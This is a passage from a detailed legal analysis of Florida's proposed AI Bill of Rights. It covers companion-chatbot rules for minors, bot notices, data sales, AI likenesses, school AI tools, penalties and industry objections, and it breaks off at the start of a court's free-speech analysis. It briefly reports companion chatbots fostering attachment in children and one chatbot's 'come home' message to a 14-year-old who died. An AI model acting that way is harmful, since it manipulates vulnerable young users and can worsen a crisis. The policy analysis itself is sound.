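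This evidence only partly supports the Florida rule. The two chatbots differed in their whole manner of speaking as well as in the disclosure, so the experiment cannot show how much the disclosure achieved by itself. The children were also reading someone else's conversation. The bill would have let a platform display its hourly notice and then have the character resume promising that it would always be there, a combination that none of these studies tested.

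Parents might not have steered their children away from the friendlier style of chatbot, which produced more attachment. Among those who stated a preference, 53% of parents chose the friendlier chatbot for their child and 29% chose the more transparent one. The children's preferences were stronger, at 67% and 14%.

The doubts about the rest of the notice do not apply to the reminder to take a break, which is meant to interrupt a long session. There is some sign that young people could use the interruption. In the Common Sense Media survey, 42% of children who used AI daily said it would be very or somewhat hard to go without it for a month. That figure covers every kind of AI, including homework help, and whether an hourly prompt would get a teenager to stop is also untested.

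### The gap on self-harm

The bill restricted what companion chatbots could write to minors on only one subject, sexual content. It required platforms to take reasonable measures to keep the chatbots from producing or sharing "materials harmful to minors", or from encouraging a child to do what such material depicts. Section 501.1737 of the Florida Senate's *2024 Florida Statutes* (2024) defines the term with a three-part test. The material as a whole must appeal to a prurient interest by contemporary community standards, show or describe sexual conduct in a patently offensive way, and lack serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value for minors.

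A message that encourages suicide does not meet this test, even though it is harmful in the ordinary sense. The bill's video-game exclusion lists "mental health, self-harm, or material harmful to minors" as separate subjects, so a court would have been unlikely to read "material harmful to minors" as including self-harm.

If a child wrote about wanting to die, the bill would have required the platform only to let a consenting parent receive an alert. The chatbot would not have had to stop the roleplay, discourage the child from suicide or offer a crisis line number. California, by contrast, requires companies to maintain a protocol for such conversations. Because Florida's alert depended on parental consent, no alert would have been sent if a child had lied about their age and their parents didn't know about the account.

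This omission is surprising, given how supporters argued for the bill. The passed text would not have prohibited the "come home" message that, according to Russon, Leek echoed on the Senate floor. The duty on sexual material might have covered some of Setzer's other conversations with the chatbot, and a parent who had consented might have received a warning if Setzer told the chatbot he wanted to harm himself.

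The bill did not require platforms to have "harm-signal detection and response procedures", but it listed them among the examples of safety controls that a company could have cited in its defense if accused of failing to block sexual material. Families could still have sued for negligence, as Garcia did, because the section left every other legal remedy in place.

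## The rights list, bot notices, data, likenesses, state contracts and schools

The list of rights that gave the bill its title took up about two of its 33 pages. The Florida Senate's *CS for SB 482* (2026), the text that senators passed in March, lists twelve rights. Later sections of the bill supplied rules for some of them. Others restated laws already in force, and a few had almost no support in either the bill or existing law.

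| Listed right | Rule behind it |
|---|---|
| To use AI lawfully to improve one's own life and the lives of others | None |
| To supervise and limit a minor child's use of AI | The bill's sections on companion chatbots and schools |
| To know whether one is communicating with a human or with AI | The bill's section on bot notices |
| To know whether AI companies collect personal or biometric data, and to expect them to protect and deidentify it | The bill's data section, for sale and disclosure only |
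| To know whether AI helped to make a political advertisement | The 2024 law on political advertisements, which is narrower |
| To sue over the commercial use of one's likeness | Florida's likeness law, which the bill amended |
| To sue people who use AI to defame one | Existing defamation law |
| To have the law's protection from crimes such as fraud and stalking, and from the making of sexual images, whether or not the criminal used AI (two rights) | Existing criminal law |
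| To stop companion chatbots, and generative AI in general, from using copyrighted characters without the owner's written consent (two rights) | Federal copyright law, for the owner |
| To stop a companion chatbot from posing as a living person without that person's written consent | Florida's likeness law, in part |

### Rights that created no entitlements

A disclaimer followed the twelfth right. Residents could exercise the rights "in accordance with existing law", and courts could not read the list as creating "new or independent rights or entitlements". A Floridian therefore could not have won a lawsuit by citing the list alone and would have needed a claim under another section of the bill or another law.

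The disclaimer mattered most where a listed right was wider than the rule behind it. The list gave residents a right to know whether AI had helped to make any political advertisement, but the 2024 law requires advertisements to disclose AI use only when they contain certain deceptive or harmful fakes of real people. A candidate could have used AI to draw a sunrise without disclosing it. The list also gave residents a right to know whether AI companies were collecting their data, but no section of the bill required companies to tell them. The list was the only part of the bill that mentioned biometric data, such as face scans and fingerprints.

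The disclaimer probably had a sensible purpose. Without it, a student could have cited the right to use AI "to improve their own lives" against a teacher who banned chatbots from an essay, or an employee could have cited it against a cautious employer. Judges would then have had to work out what such a broad right meant.

As a result, the list provided less than the bill's title implied. Martinez described the bill as defining a series of rights that go beyond traditional data privacy, which is a natural reading of the list but overlooks the disclaimer. Grall attacked this mismatch when the bill returned to the Senate in April. Costeines (2026) reported in *Florida Senate Again Passes AI Bill of Rights, House Approval Dead* that Grall said senators were "doing more harm than good" when the words "do not match up with actual rights", because people would believe that the legislature had acted.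 Brodeur told senators that the bill's principles were not new, citing as one example the principle that companies should not exploit a person's image without consent.

Grall was right about the list but less persuasive about the bill as a whole, because the attorney general could have enforced the consent rule, the notices and the data rule regardless of how the disclaimer affected the list.

The list could do little on its own. For example, it included a right to stop a chatbot from posing as a living person, but no section of the bill required platforms to get that person's consent or set a penalty for failing to do so. If a companion app offered a character with the name and face of a Tampa weather presenter who never agreed to it, and she sued on the basis of the list, the company would point to the disclaimer and almost certainly win.

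She would have to rely on Florida's likeness law instead. If the app used her name or face to attract paying customers, she would have a good claim, but she would have had much the same claim before the bill. If the app changed her name and copied only her catchphrases and manner, her claim would be much weaker, even if viewers recognised her. The likeness law also accepts oral consent, so she would lose if she had once agreed over the phone, although the listed right called for written consent.

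A user fooled by the character would be worse off than the presenter, because the likeness law gives a claim only to the person whose likeness a company has used, or to someone who can license it. The list, by contrast, gave the right to all residents, including those nobody had impersonated.

### Notices on almost every bot

The section on bot notices would have required anyone who made a bot available to people in Florida to tell users, at the start of an interaction and at least once an hour, that they were not talking to a human. A pop-up or another prominent notice would have been enough. A bot without a screen would have had to inform the user in some other way, presumably by saying so aloud.

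The only exemption was for bots used solely by employees for a business's internal operations. An airline's customer-service bot fell outside the companion chatbot rules but would still have needed a notice. So would an online tutor that a school gave its students, and probably a character in an online game. The exemption may also have been narrower than the drafters intended. A business that let an outside contractor use its internal bot would have lost the exemption, since the contractor is not an employee. A county office could have claimed it only if a court treated the county as a business.

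The definition of a bot causes more trouble. It covered online software whose "account" acts or posts with little or no involvement by a person, which fits a social media account better than a help window on a shop's website. But a social media account may have no way to show the required notice. For example, a weather service that posts storm warnings through an automated account on someone else's network cannot make the network show each reader a reminder every hour. It could put a notice in its profile, but the attorney general might not consider that prominent.

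The definition could also have missed cases where people are easily misled. Suppose an insurer has AI write its replies to customers, and an employee glances at each one before sending it. The insurer could argue that the replies result from a natural person's actions, so no bot is involved and no notice is required, even though the customer believes the employee wrote them. The bill also had no rule for a conversation that passes from a bot to a human partway through, when the opening notice stops being true.

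The duty would have cost most companies little, because a line at the top of a chat window is inexpensive to add and few customer service conversations last an hour. Florida Senate staff noted that Colorado, Maine, Texas and Utah had recently passed their own disclosure laws, so many national companies would have had some form of notice to adapt.

The benefit for adults is less clear. In the experiment on chatbot labels described earlier, nearly everyone who saw no label knew they had been talking to a chatbot. A notice is probably most useful where AI is hard to recognise, as on a phone line with a natural voice. The best defence of the rule may be Albritton's argument that people have a right to know what they are talking to, which would oblige a company to tell them even if most had already guessed.

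### The sale and disclosure of personal data

The bill's data section barred an "artificial intelligence technology company" from selling or disclosing users' personal information unless the company had deidentified it. Leek added an exception on the floor for sales and disclosures that federal law specifically authorises.

Deidentified data is data that nobody can reasonably link to an identifiable person or to that person's device. A company that held such data had four duties, which closely follow those in Florida's 2023 data law:

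- take reasonable measures to ensure that nobody can associate the data with a user
- keep the data in deidentified form, and never try to reidentify it except to test its own methods
- bind anyone who receives the data, by contract, to the same rules
- set up procedures to prevent accidental releases

This standard is hard to meet for chatbot conversations. Suppose a woman tells a chatbot that she teaches third grade at the only school in her town and that her husband has just entered rehab. Even if the company deleted her name and email address, a neighbour would still recognise her. To sell the conversation lawfully, the company would also have to remove personal details like these, and there may be little left worth buying.

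The section's weakness was its breadth. The definition of an AI technology company included any business or organisation that developed AI products, collected data for them or "implements artificial intelligence technology". On a literal reading, a florist in Ocala who added an AI assistant to her website to help customers choose bouquets would run an AI technology company, and a Floridian who ordered through the site would be a user. If the florist gave the customer's name and phone number to a courier, she would break the rule, because she would be disclosing personal information that she had not deidentified and no federal law specifically authorises the disclosure.

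An attorney general would probably not bring that case, and a court would look for a narrower reading, perhaps one limited to information that the AI product collects. But the text contained no such limit. It also had no exception for disclosures that customers agree to, or for firms that handle data on a company's behalf, such as cloud storage providers, although the 2023 law treats these "processors" separately from other third parties. A clinic could have relied on the federal rules that allow it to share patient records for billing, but a plumber who used an AI receptionist and passed a job to a subcontractor would have had no similar rules to rely on.

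The section conflicted with other parts of the bill. One provision required a companion chatbot platform to give a consenting parent copies of a child's conversations, which would disclose a user's personal information. Another required the company behind a school's AI tutor to let parents see their child's account. A court would surely have let these specific duties override the general ban, but a careful drafter would have said so. The Computer and Communications Industry Association complained in April that the bill's definitions were vague, according to The Capitolist's *Tech Trade Group Raises Concerns Over Florida AI Bill of Rights* (2026), and that complaint is reasonable for this section.

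The bill defined sixteen terms, including "pop-up" and "video game", but not "personal information". A judge could have inferred from the definition of deidentified data that personal information is anything that can reasonably be linked to a person or a device, including the code that identifies a phone to advertisers. A judge could also have chosen a narrower everyday meaning, such as names, addresses and account numbers. The Department of Legal Affairs had the power to write rules for this section and might have used it to define the term.

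The ban also favoured large companies. It restricted selling and disclosing personal information, but companies could still collect as much as they liked, keep it indefinitely and use it for their own purposes. A company with both a chatbot and an advertising business could have used a teenager's conversations to choose which advertisements to show, as long as it did the matching itself and gave the advertiser no personal information. A smaller company that had to send the data to an outside advertising firm could not have done this.

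### AI-generated likenesses

The bill would have added a separate ban to Florida's likeness law, covering the commercial use without consent of likenesses "created through generative artificial intelligence". It defined generative AI as systems that imitate their input data to produce synthetic images, video, audio, text and other content.

Martinez considers this perhaps the most novel and legally significant part of the bill. He argues that existing law developed around human actors and separate commercial uses, and leaves people with limited recourse now that anyone can produce convincing fakes quickly and in bulk. The argument has some merit, because a company could claim that an image invented by a machine is not really an image of anyone. The new wording would have ruled out that defence, but the existing law's wording is probably broad enough to defeat it too.

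The bill did less to protect voices. It added "image" throughout the likeness law but never mentioned voice, although a cloned voice is one of the easiest fakes to make. If a roofing company used an AI-generated version of a retired quarterback's voice in a radio advertisement without naming him, he would have had to persuade a court that a voice is a likeness. The bill's definition of generative AI included audio, which would have helped his case.

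The ban covered only public use for trade, advertising or another commercial purpose. A student who made a humiliating fake video of a classmate and posted it for fun would not have broken this rule, though the classmate might have had a claim for defamation or invasion of privacy.

A living person could consent in writing or orally, or could authorise someone else in writing to license their likeness. For a dead person, consent had to come from someone with written authority to license the likeness or, if there was no such person, from the surviving spouse or any one of the children. A widow could therefore have approved an AI version of her late husband in an advertisement over the objections of all his children, even if she had remarried.

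This section would not have let the parents of a teenager who died refuse consent or sue unless they had written authority to license their child's likeness. The existing law has the same gap. It is surprising that nobody closed it in this bill, since Leek introduced the bill on the Senate floor by quoting a chatbot's words to a 14-year-old who died.

The bill would also have weakened the protection of living children, probably by accident. Under existing law, a parent or guardian gives consent on behalf of a minor. The bill would have replaced the sentence that says so with one that covered only the minor children of a dead person. A company could then have argued that a 15-year-old influencer's own spoken consent was enough. Florida's general rules on contracts with minors might have defeated that argument, but the existing sentence rules it out.

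The existing law's 40-year limit would have applied to AI likenesses too, so an advertiser in 2026 would not have needed the family's permission to use AI to recreate an actor who died in 1980. The limit mattered less when advertisers could use only old photographs and film.

The new exception for news reports that acknowledge doubts about authenticity suits coverage of a video whose authenticity is uncertain, but not of one that everyone knows is fake. A newspaper that published a proven fake to debunk it would have had to rely on an older exception for genuine news reports that do not use the likeness for advertising. That exception would probably have been enough.

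### State and local contracts

Since 2023 Florida has barred state and local government bodies from contracts that would give people's identifying information to companies with certain ties to a "foreign country of concern". Florida Senate staff list seven such countries: China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba, Syria and Venezuela under the Maduro regime. The bill would have extended the ban to contracts for AI, even if the company would receive no personal information.

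The new ban would have stopped public bodies from "knowingly" signing an AI contract with a company if the government of one of the seven countries owned it or had a controlling interest in it, if it was organised under the laws of one of those countries, or if its principal place of business was in one of them. From July 1, 2026, any company wanting to sell AI to a public body would also have had to supply an affidavit, signed under penalty of perjury, that none of these descriptions applied to it.

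The affidavit would have created more work than the ban. It would have been required even where AI was only "a portion or an option" of the product, which is true of a growing share of ordinary software. A Florida company that sold payroll software with an AI help feature would have had to swear, for example, that it was not owned by the Cuban government.

As written, the ban on extending or renewing contracts applied to any contract with a company that had the listed ties, because the sentence did not mention AI. Senate staff read it as limited to AI contracts, which is surely what Leek meant, but a cautious county lawyer might still have hesitated to renew a printer contract with a Chinese manufacturer.

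In other respects the ban was narrower than DeSantis's original proposal to stop agencies from using Chinese AI tools altogether. A public body could not have signed a contract with DeepSeek, which is based in China. But an American firm could have downloaded one of DeepSeek's freely available models, run it on its own servers in Florida, signed the affidavit truthfully and sold the service to a state agency. This arrangement largely removes the risk of a Chinese company receiving the state's data. The bill did not address the concern that a Chinese model may give slanted answers or contain hidden flaws, because the ban depended on who sold the service, not who built the model.

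### AI in schools

Florida's schools were already using AI when the Senate debated how to limit it. Senate staff reported in April that Miami-Dade's school district was providing free AI tools in classrooms and that Pasco County was using AI to help staff identify individual students' needs. The tools students used most were Google's Gemini, Khanmigo (an AI tutor), Canva and Microsoft Copilot. According to the Miami Herald, a University of Florida analysis found that fewer than a quarter of districts mentioned AI in their codes of conduct, and those that did were mainly concerned with cheating.

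The bill's school section covered public and private schools, school districts and providers of the state's free prekindergarten program. It applied to "AI instructional tools", meaning software that a school gives students for learning and that is not designed, marketed or configured to simulate friendship or meet social needs.

*Artificial Intelligence in the Classroom*, by the law firm RumbergerKirk, predicted that the line between these tools and companion chatbots would be critical when schools vetted products, and said that tools meant to mimic companionship could not operate as instructional tools. The bill only excluded such products from the definition of instructional tools; it did not ban them from schools. If a product met the full definition of a companion chatbot, a parent would have had to consent before the child could hold an account. But a reading app might have a cartoon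 owl that begs children to stay for one more story and remembers nothing about them afterwards. The begging could have taken the app outside the school rules, and the lack of memory would have kept it outside the companion rules. The manipulative app would then have faced fewer restrictions than a plain one.

Leek's three exceptions to the ban on AI instructional tools before grade 6, when most students are about 11, covered supervised use, English learners and students with disabilities. A nine-year-old could have used a school's AI reading tutor alone at home only if the child was an English learner or had a disability. The ban could have restricted a tutoring program that the legislature created in 2024, which supports automated tutoring software for students from kindergarten to grade 5. If that software used AI, districts would have had to make sure that staff supervised its use.

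From grade 6, a school must send a parent a notice before giving a student a login for an AI tool such as a tutor. The notice must name the tool and its purpose, describe in general terms how students will use it, and explain how to opt out and how to see the student's account. If the parent does nothing, the student gets the login. If the parent opts out, a public school must provide another activity that meets a comparable requirement, without penalizing the student. A private school has no such duty, so it could leave the student without an alternative.

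If a parent wanted to see what a child did with an AI tutor, the company could have either provided a read-only login or answered a written request within 30 days, a long wait for a parent with a specific worry. The parent might not have seen much, because the company would not have had to keep transcripts beyond its ordinary records. A parent who consented to a companion chatbot, by contrast, could have demanded copies of every conversation.

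A school would have had to send a notice only before giving a student "access credentials". A teacher who put a chatbot on the classroom screen and typed in the students' questions would not have had to notify anyone. The father would still have had a right to opt out, but he might never have learned that the class was using a chatbot.

### The dispute over opting out

Grall wanted schools to wait for a parent's permission. Grall feared busy parents would overlook an opt-out, Russon reported, and told senators, "We can't treat this like all of the other opt-outs" in Florida law. Those include opt-outs from lessons on reproductive health and from data collection by school districts. Grall thought AI tools were different because they collect sensitive data about children and make predictions from it.

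Florida's student privacy law addresses part of this concern. According to Florida Senate staff, companies that run online services for schools may not sell students' information or use it for targeted advertising. They also may not profile students, except for school purposes. But that exception permits much of what worried Grall. For example, an AI tutor that predicts which children will fall behind in mathematics is profiling them for a school purpose.

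Leek replied, according to Russon, that the students using AI in Florida's schools were those with disabilities and those learning English. If their parents were not paying attention and never returned the form, he said, an opt-in would take the tools away from the students who needed them most.

Both senators assumed that many parents would not respond, so they disagreed over whether it was worse to give AI to a child whose parents would have refused it or to withhold it from a child whose parents would have agreed. Leek's concern is a good reason to exempt the two groups he named, but a much weaker reason to reject an opt-in for everyone else. His amendment exempted both groups from the grade 6 limit, and he could have combined the same exemptions with Grall's opt-in.

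An opt-in would have created extra work for teachers, a problem neither senator is reported to have raised. Grall's amendment, as the Florida Senate published it, required public schools to provide an alternative activity for every student whose parent had not given permission. If a third of the permission forms never came back, a teacher would have had to prepare two versions of each AI lesson. Many teachers would probably have dropped the AI version, and Grall might have welcomed that.

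Her amendment was also stricter than Leek's because it would have barred schools, with no exceptions, from "using" instructional tools before grade 6 as well as from giving students access to them. A second-grade teacher could not have used one to translate instructions for a child who had just arrived from Haiti. But her definition of a school left out the prekindergarten providers that Leek's version covered, so private ones could have escaped her ban.

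Russon described the opt-out as Leek's compromise with Grall, but it was already in the text that the Appropriations Committee approved in February. On the floor, Grall won a weakened form of the grade 6 limit. Senator Gayle Harrell defended the bill as "the beginning of a whole conversation". In April, Grall was the only senator to vote against the bill. Costeines quotes her as saying that the Senate had "lulled parents into believing that we are actually protecting when we are not". The Florida Senate's *Journal of the Senate* (2026) lists Leek as excused that day.

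The school section had no penalty of its own. It would have been part of Florida's education law, outside the consumer protection rules that the attorney general was to enforce, and it gave parents no new right to sue. It did not specify what would happen if a school ignored a parent's opt-out or a company never answered a parent's request to see the account.

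## Penalties and enforcement

Leek tied the penalties for violating the bill's consumer rules to an existing statute, the Florida Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act, which prohibits unconscionable, deceptive or unfair conduct in business. Normally an enforcer has to show that a practice was deceptive or unfair. The bill would have removed that requirement by defining any violation of its rules as a deceptive or unfair practice. For example, the attorney general would have had to prove that a shop's chatbot displayed no notice, but not that any customer had mistaken it for a person.

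### Who could sue

Three kinds of plaintiff can normally sue under the act. Local state attorneys can sue over violations in their area, and the Department of Legal Affairs can sue when a violation crosses local boundaries or the state attorney defers or fails to act, according to Florida Senate staff. Consumers can also sue for a court order against the business and for their actual losses and legal fees, according to the Florida Senate's *Other individual remedies* (2023).

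Only the department could have enforced the bill's bot and data rules. If a company had unlawfully sold a user's conversations with a chatbot, the user could have complained to the department but could not have sued under the bill.

Only the department could have used the act against companion chatbot platforms too, but the bill gave minors a separate claim. A platform that knowingly or recklessly broke any of the companion rules, including the hourly reminder, would have owed a minor account holder up to $10,000 in damages, plus court costs and reasonable legal fees. The family would have had to sue within one year of when they knew, or reasonably should have known, of the violation. WLRN described the damages more narrowly, as compensation for a minor whom a platform "recklessly allows" in without parental consent.

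The claim belonged to the child, so a parent whose request for copies of the child's conversations was refused by the platform could have sued only on the child's behalf. The bill did not specify whether the child would have had to prove a loss. A teenager who turned 18 before suing might have lost the claim, because the bill allowed actions only on behalf of a "minor account holder". The $10,000 limit did not apply to other lawsuits, such as negligence claims like Garcia's.

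### Three sets of penalties

| | Companion rules for minors | Bot notices | Data rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defendant | Companion chatbot platform | Bot operator | AI technology company |
| State of mind the department must prove | Knowing or reckless | None | None |
| Maximum civil penalty per violation | $50,000 | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Punitive damages | For a consistent pattern of knowing or reckless conduct | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
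| Minor's own claim | Up to $10,000 | None | None |
| Cure period | 45 days at the department's discretion, with an exception for disregarding age | 45 days at the department's discretion | 45 days at the department's discretion |

The maximum penalty was $50,000, five times the act's usual one. According to the Florida Senate's *Civil penalty* (2023), a business normally pays up to $10,000 for each wilful violation, meaning one where it knew or should have known that its conduct was unfair, deceptive or against the department's rules. The bill's higher penalty applied to violations involving companion chatbots, bots and data. Companion chatbot cases required proof of recklessness, which is harder to show than that a business "should have known", while the bill removed the wilfulness test for bots and data.

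The bill was therefore strictest about its least serious violations. The florist in Ocala who gave a customer's phone number to a courier could have faced a penalty of up to $50,000 without realising that she had broken any rule. A company whose companion app let in a 12-year-old because it was careless, but not reckless, would have owed nothing under the bill. There is a case for strict liability on notices, because a company can easily check whether its chatbot displays one, but the case is much weaker for a data rule whose scope was so unclear.

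The act's protection for honest mistakes would not have covered the bill's $50,000 penalty. The Florida Senate's *Remedies of enforcing authority* (2023) limits what the state can recover from a business that had reasonable procedures and broke the law through a genuine error, but only under that section, which deals with damages and court orders. The penalty was in a different section, so the florist would have had to depend on the department's leniency.

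The department could also have asked a court to stop a practice, order compensation for consumers or restrict a company's future business. Before suing for damages, the attorney general has to determine in writing that the case serves the public interest. This requirement is probably easy to meet, as the Florida Attorney General (2025) addressed it in one sentence of a complaint against Snapchat's owner, Snap, under the 2024 social media law.

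### Who lost the usual exemptions

The act normally exempts several kinds of business and claim, including banks, insurers, and claims for personal injury or death (Florida Senate, *Application*, 2026). Under the bill, none of the exemptions would have applied to the bot and data rules, so a bank's customer-service bot would also have needed a notice.

This created a problem for the data rule that Leek only partly fixed. One of the exemptions protects conduct that federal or state law requires or specifically permits. Leek's floor amendment restored that protection only for disclosures that federal law authorises. On a literal reading, a company that disclosed a user's details because a Florida statute required it would still have broken the rule. A court would surely have excused the company, but the drafters could have avoided the question by adding "or state".

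The companion section did not remove the exemptions. This may have been an oversight, because the Florida Senate's *Social media use for minors* (2024) shows that the 2024 law on which Leek modelled the section does remove them. The department therefore probably could not have used the act to recover damages for the family of a child who died, and the family would have had to bring its own case. A platform whose users write the characters might also have tried the exemption for those who distribute material on behalf of others without actual knowledge that it breaks the act, but this would be a weak argument for replies that the company's own model had generated.

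### The cure period, step by step

The procedure was nearly the same for all three sets of rules:

1. The department notifies the company in writing of an alleged violation.
2. The department decides whether to give the company 45 calendar days to fix it. It may consider how many violations there have been and how often, how likely they are to injure the public, and the safety of people or property.
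3. If the company fixes the problem to the department's satisfaction and supplies proof, the department may not sue over that violation.
4. If the company does not fix it in time, the department may sue.

The department could also have sent a "letter of guidance" warning the company that it would get no cure period for future violations. It could have sent the letter when it granted the 45 days or after the company fixed the problem.

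Under the text that the Florida Senate passed, the department "may" grant a company 45 days to fix a violation, but it could have refused even a company accused of a single, fairly minor violation. WLRN overstated this provision when it wrote that companies "would have a 45-day 'cure period'". It also wrote that companies could face $50,000 fines, the maximum for each violation, if they did not fix their mistakes or if the attorney general considered the violations too egregious.

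A companion platform would have had no cure period if it "willfully or knowingly disregarded the account holder's age". This exception was narrower than the rule on liability, which also covered recklessness. If a girl told a platform's support staff that she was 13 and they left her account open without asking for a parent's consent, the platform would have had no cure period. If a platform accepted obviously false birth dates without looking at them, a court might have called that reckless, but the department could still have given the platform 45 days to cure the violation.

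Some violations are easier to cure than others. A business can quickly add a missing notice, and a platform can get a parent's consent or close the child's account. A company that has sold personal data cannot easily get it back, because the buyer may already have copied it or passed it on. The bill left the department to decide what would count as a cure.

A cure would have stopped only the department's lawsuit. A platform that quickly closed an unlawful account might have avoided the state's penalty, but the child could still have claimed up to $10,000.

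Florida's 2024 social media law has no cure period, so the bill treated companion chatbot companies more leniently than the state treats social media companies. That leniency is hard to reconcile with Leek's view that chatbot relationships are inherently evil. The cure period is easier to justify on the grounds that the rules were new and often vague, and a company that had misread them in good faith deserved a chance to comply.

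### Technical standards as evidence

A company accused of a violation could have shown the department that it followed recognised standards for managing AI risks. The bill referred to the "AI Risk Management Framework, ISO 42001" of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, but these are two separate documents. NIST publishes the framework, which is voluntary guidance, and the International Organization for Standardization publishes ISO 42001, a standard for how an organisation runs its AI systems. The wording left it unclear whether a company had to follow both.

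For companion chatbots, this evidence was relevant only to the duty to take reasonable measures against sexual material. A platform could have submitted conversation logs, the status of its parental controls, its procedures for detecting signs of harm, and proof that it had deleted data. A bot operator could have shown that its notices were conspicuous and accessible. The data rule required more, including a risk management programme with assessed controls for deidentification, monitoring and auditing.

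None of this would have guaranteed protection, because the company could only offer the information for the department's "consideration". That limit seems right, because both documents concern how an organisation manages risk, and a company can have excellent procedures and still run a chatbot that sends sexual messages to a child. The option would also have helped large companies most, since they are more likely to already have compliance staff and audited systems.

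### Subpoenas

If the department had reason to believe that someone was violating the bill, it could have questioned witnesses under oath and subpoenaed documents. The recipient of a subpoena could have asked a Florida circuit court to change or cancel it within five business days or by the date the material was due, whichever was later. If a company's records were outside Florida, it could have let the department inspect them there.

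The department already has almost identical powers under the act (Florida Senate, *Investigative powers of enforcing authority*, 2024). The bill would mainly have changed the penalty for obstruction. Someone who deliberately evades a subpoena, or who destroys or falsifies documents, currently faces a civil penalty of up to $5,000. The bill would have raised that to up to $5,000 a week, the same as in the social media law.

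A company that withheld the documents for a year would then have owed at most $260,000, plus legal fees and costs. If the documents could prove 200 violations at $50,000 each, a company might have chosen to owe that amount rather than risk $10 million in penalties. The department's stronger option was to ask a court to order the company to comply.

The bill had no equivalent of the Florida Senate's confidentiality rule for social media investigations, which keeps material secret during an investigation and protects personal details afterwards. Chatbot investigators could have obtained thousands of children's private conversations, so the legislature should have ensured that another law protected those conversations.

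### What 200 unlawful accounts could cost

Suppose a companion app has 200 Florida minors with accounts and no parental consent. If each account is one violation and the company acted knowingly or recklessly every time, the maximum civil penalty is 200 × $50,000, or $10 million. Under the act's ordinary $10,000 limit, the maximum would be $2 million. If every child also sues and wins the maximum of $10,000, the company owes another $2 million, plus legal fees and any punitive damages.

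The maximums depend on what the app knew. Suppose 50 of the children gave their real ages and the app ignored them, while the other 150 claimed to be adults and a court finds that the app was not reckless to believe them. Only 50 accounts would count, and the maximums would fall to $2.5 million in penalties and $500,000 in private damages. The app could not have asked for a cure period for those 50 because it knowingly disregarded their ages.

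If the app did not know the 200 children's ages but was reckless about them, it might have received a 45-day cure period. Closing the accounts in that time might have eliminated the state's $10 million claim, but the children's $2 million claim would have remained.

All these figures treat each account as one violation, but the bill never defined what counted as one. The app's lawyers could have argued that a faulty sign-up page was only one violation, with a maximum penalty of $50,000. The department could instead have counted each missing notice. If the 200 children each had one conversation a day for 30 days and the app never displayed the opening notice, that would be 6,000 violations and a maximum penalty of $300 million.

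A judge would be unlikely to accept either extreme and would probably choose a penalty well below the maximum. But a company deciding whether to settle would have had very little idea how large a penalty it risked. The drafters could have fixed this with one sentence defining a single violation. According to Florida Senate staff, the state's likeness law already does this for the unauthorised use of a service member's image, counting each commercial transaction as a violation.

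Whether $10 million would deter a company depends on its size. That amount could put a start-up out of business, but it is about 0.3% of Snap's 2024 North American revenue, which was more than $3.2 billion according to the Florida Attorney General's complaint.

### Who would have done the work

The department requested $987,062, or about $165,000 for each of the six new attorneys and investigators. They would have screened complaints, investigated "complex matters and new technologies", written rules and taken companies to court, according to the February analysis by Florida Senate staff. About twenty maximum penalties would have equaled the cost, but the act sends ordinary civil penalties to the state's general fund rather than to the department.

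By April the request had disappeared. In their analysis of SB 2-D, Florida Senate staff expected the department to have "sufficient existing resources", although the duties and penalties were essentially the same. They did not explain the change. The department may have found that it could manage without the extra money, or supporters may have wanted a bill that required no new spending for a special session. Either way, department staff would have had to enforce the new rules alongside their existing consumer cases.

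Even six more people would have been a small team for a law that covered almost every business with a chatbot. The department would have had to rely heavily on complaints, warning letters and a few cases against well-known companies. It might also have needed outside experts, because it asked for no engineers and lawyers alone would struggle to judge whether a company had really deidentified its data.

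Complaints are a poor way to find violations of the companion rules. A child who has lied about her age to keep a chatbot friend is unlikely to report the platform, and her parents may not know the account exists. Missing notices are far easier to find and prove, because an investigator can check a company's website and need not show what anyone at the company knew. An understaffed department would therefore have been tempted to pursue missing notices first, even though the children's rules were the main reason for the bill.

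## Constitutional and industry objections

The Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA, 2026) set out the industry's case in a letter to Leek and the rest of the Senate on January 9, about six weeks before the February rewrite. Most of the letter was about cost and clarity. Only a few sentences addressed the First Amendment, although free speech was the objection most likely to persuade a court to block the rules for children.

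### The industry's five complaints

CCIA's first objection was that the bill's definitions of AI, AI companies, bots and companion chatbots were broad enough to cover customer service chats, office software, educational platforms, accessibility tools and automated moderation. It predicted that companies unsure whether the law applied to them would remove features or withdraw services. The letter included no example of a company that had done so in another state.

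CCIA overstated this complaint when it wrote that the bill treated all these products as equivalent. *SB 482* as filed (Leek, 2026) already excluded customer service and many business tools from the companion chatbot rules. The rewrite narrowed those rules further and eased the notice requirement, but Leek did not change the two definitions that most needed work, "bot" and "artificial intelligence technology company".

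The second complaint concerned privacy and speech. CCIA argued that the companion rules, backed by heavy penalties, would push platforms to shut minors out altogether, and that teenagers have a constitutional right to information. This was its strongest argument, because a platform that risked a penalty for mishandling a child's account could avoid that risk by refusing every child, including those whose parents consented. The rewrite kept the consent rule, the copies for parents and the self-harm alerts. It also reduced the number of general assistants likely to count as companions, so teenagers would have stood to lose fewer useful tools.

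CCIA also objected to "constant monitoring". The bill did not explicitly require monitoring, but a platform cannot tell a parent that a child has mentioned self-harm unless a person or a program reads the conversation.

CCIA called the liability standard, "knowing or reckless", undefined and highly subjective. That complaint is weak, because courts routinely apply both words and the test protected companies that made honest mistakes. CCIA was more persuasive when it asked for a chance to correct good-faith errors before penalties applied. Leek's rewrite allowed this through the 45-day cure period, though only at the attorney general's discretion. The rewrite also restored companion platforms' access to the consumer protection act's usual exemptions, which the filed bill had denied them. It kept punitive damages and the child's own claim for up to $10,000.

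CCIA's fourth complaint was that the likeness rules could make technology providers liable for what their customers did. It wanted liability limited to those who actually knew of a misuse, and a procedure for taking material down on request. The rewrite added neither. The risk was small for the maker of an image generator, who does not normally publish the customer's advertisement, but greater for a website that displays it. Florida law already protects broadcasters, newspapers and magazines from damages if they carry a paid advertisement without knowing that consent is missing. Leek, whose bill reprinted that section, could have extended the protection to websites.

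The last complaint, that Florida would add to a patchwork of state laws, was one that no redrafting could have met.

### The lawsuit over the 2024 social media law

CCIA and its ally NetChoice were already challenging similar rules in a suit against Florida's 2024 social media law. According to a timeline by NetChoice, the court dismissed the suit in March 2025 because the groups had not shown standing, meaning a sufficient stake in the dispute. They filed a new complaint two weeks later, and Judge Mark Walker blocked the law that June. In November, the Eleventh Circuit voted 2–1 to let Florida enforce the law during the appeal (WUSF, 2025).

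Branch (2025), in *Computer & Communications Industry Association v. Uthmeier*, wrote the majority's order. Judge Branch took the free speech question in three steps:

1. Does the law implicate the First Amendment at all?
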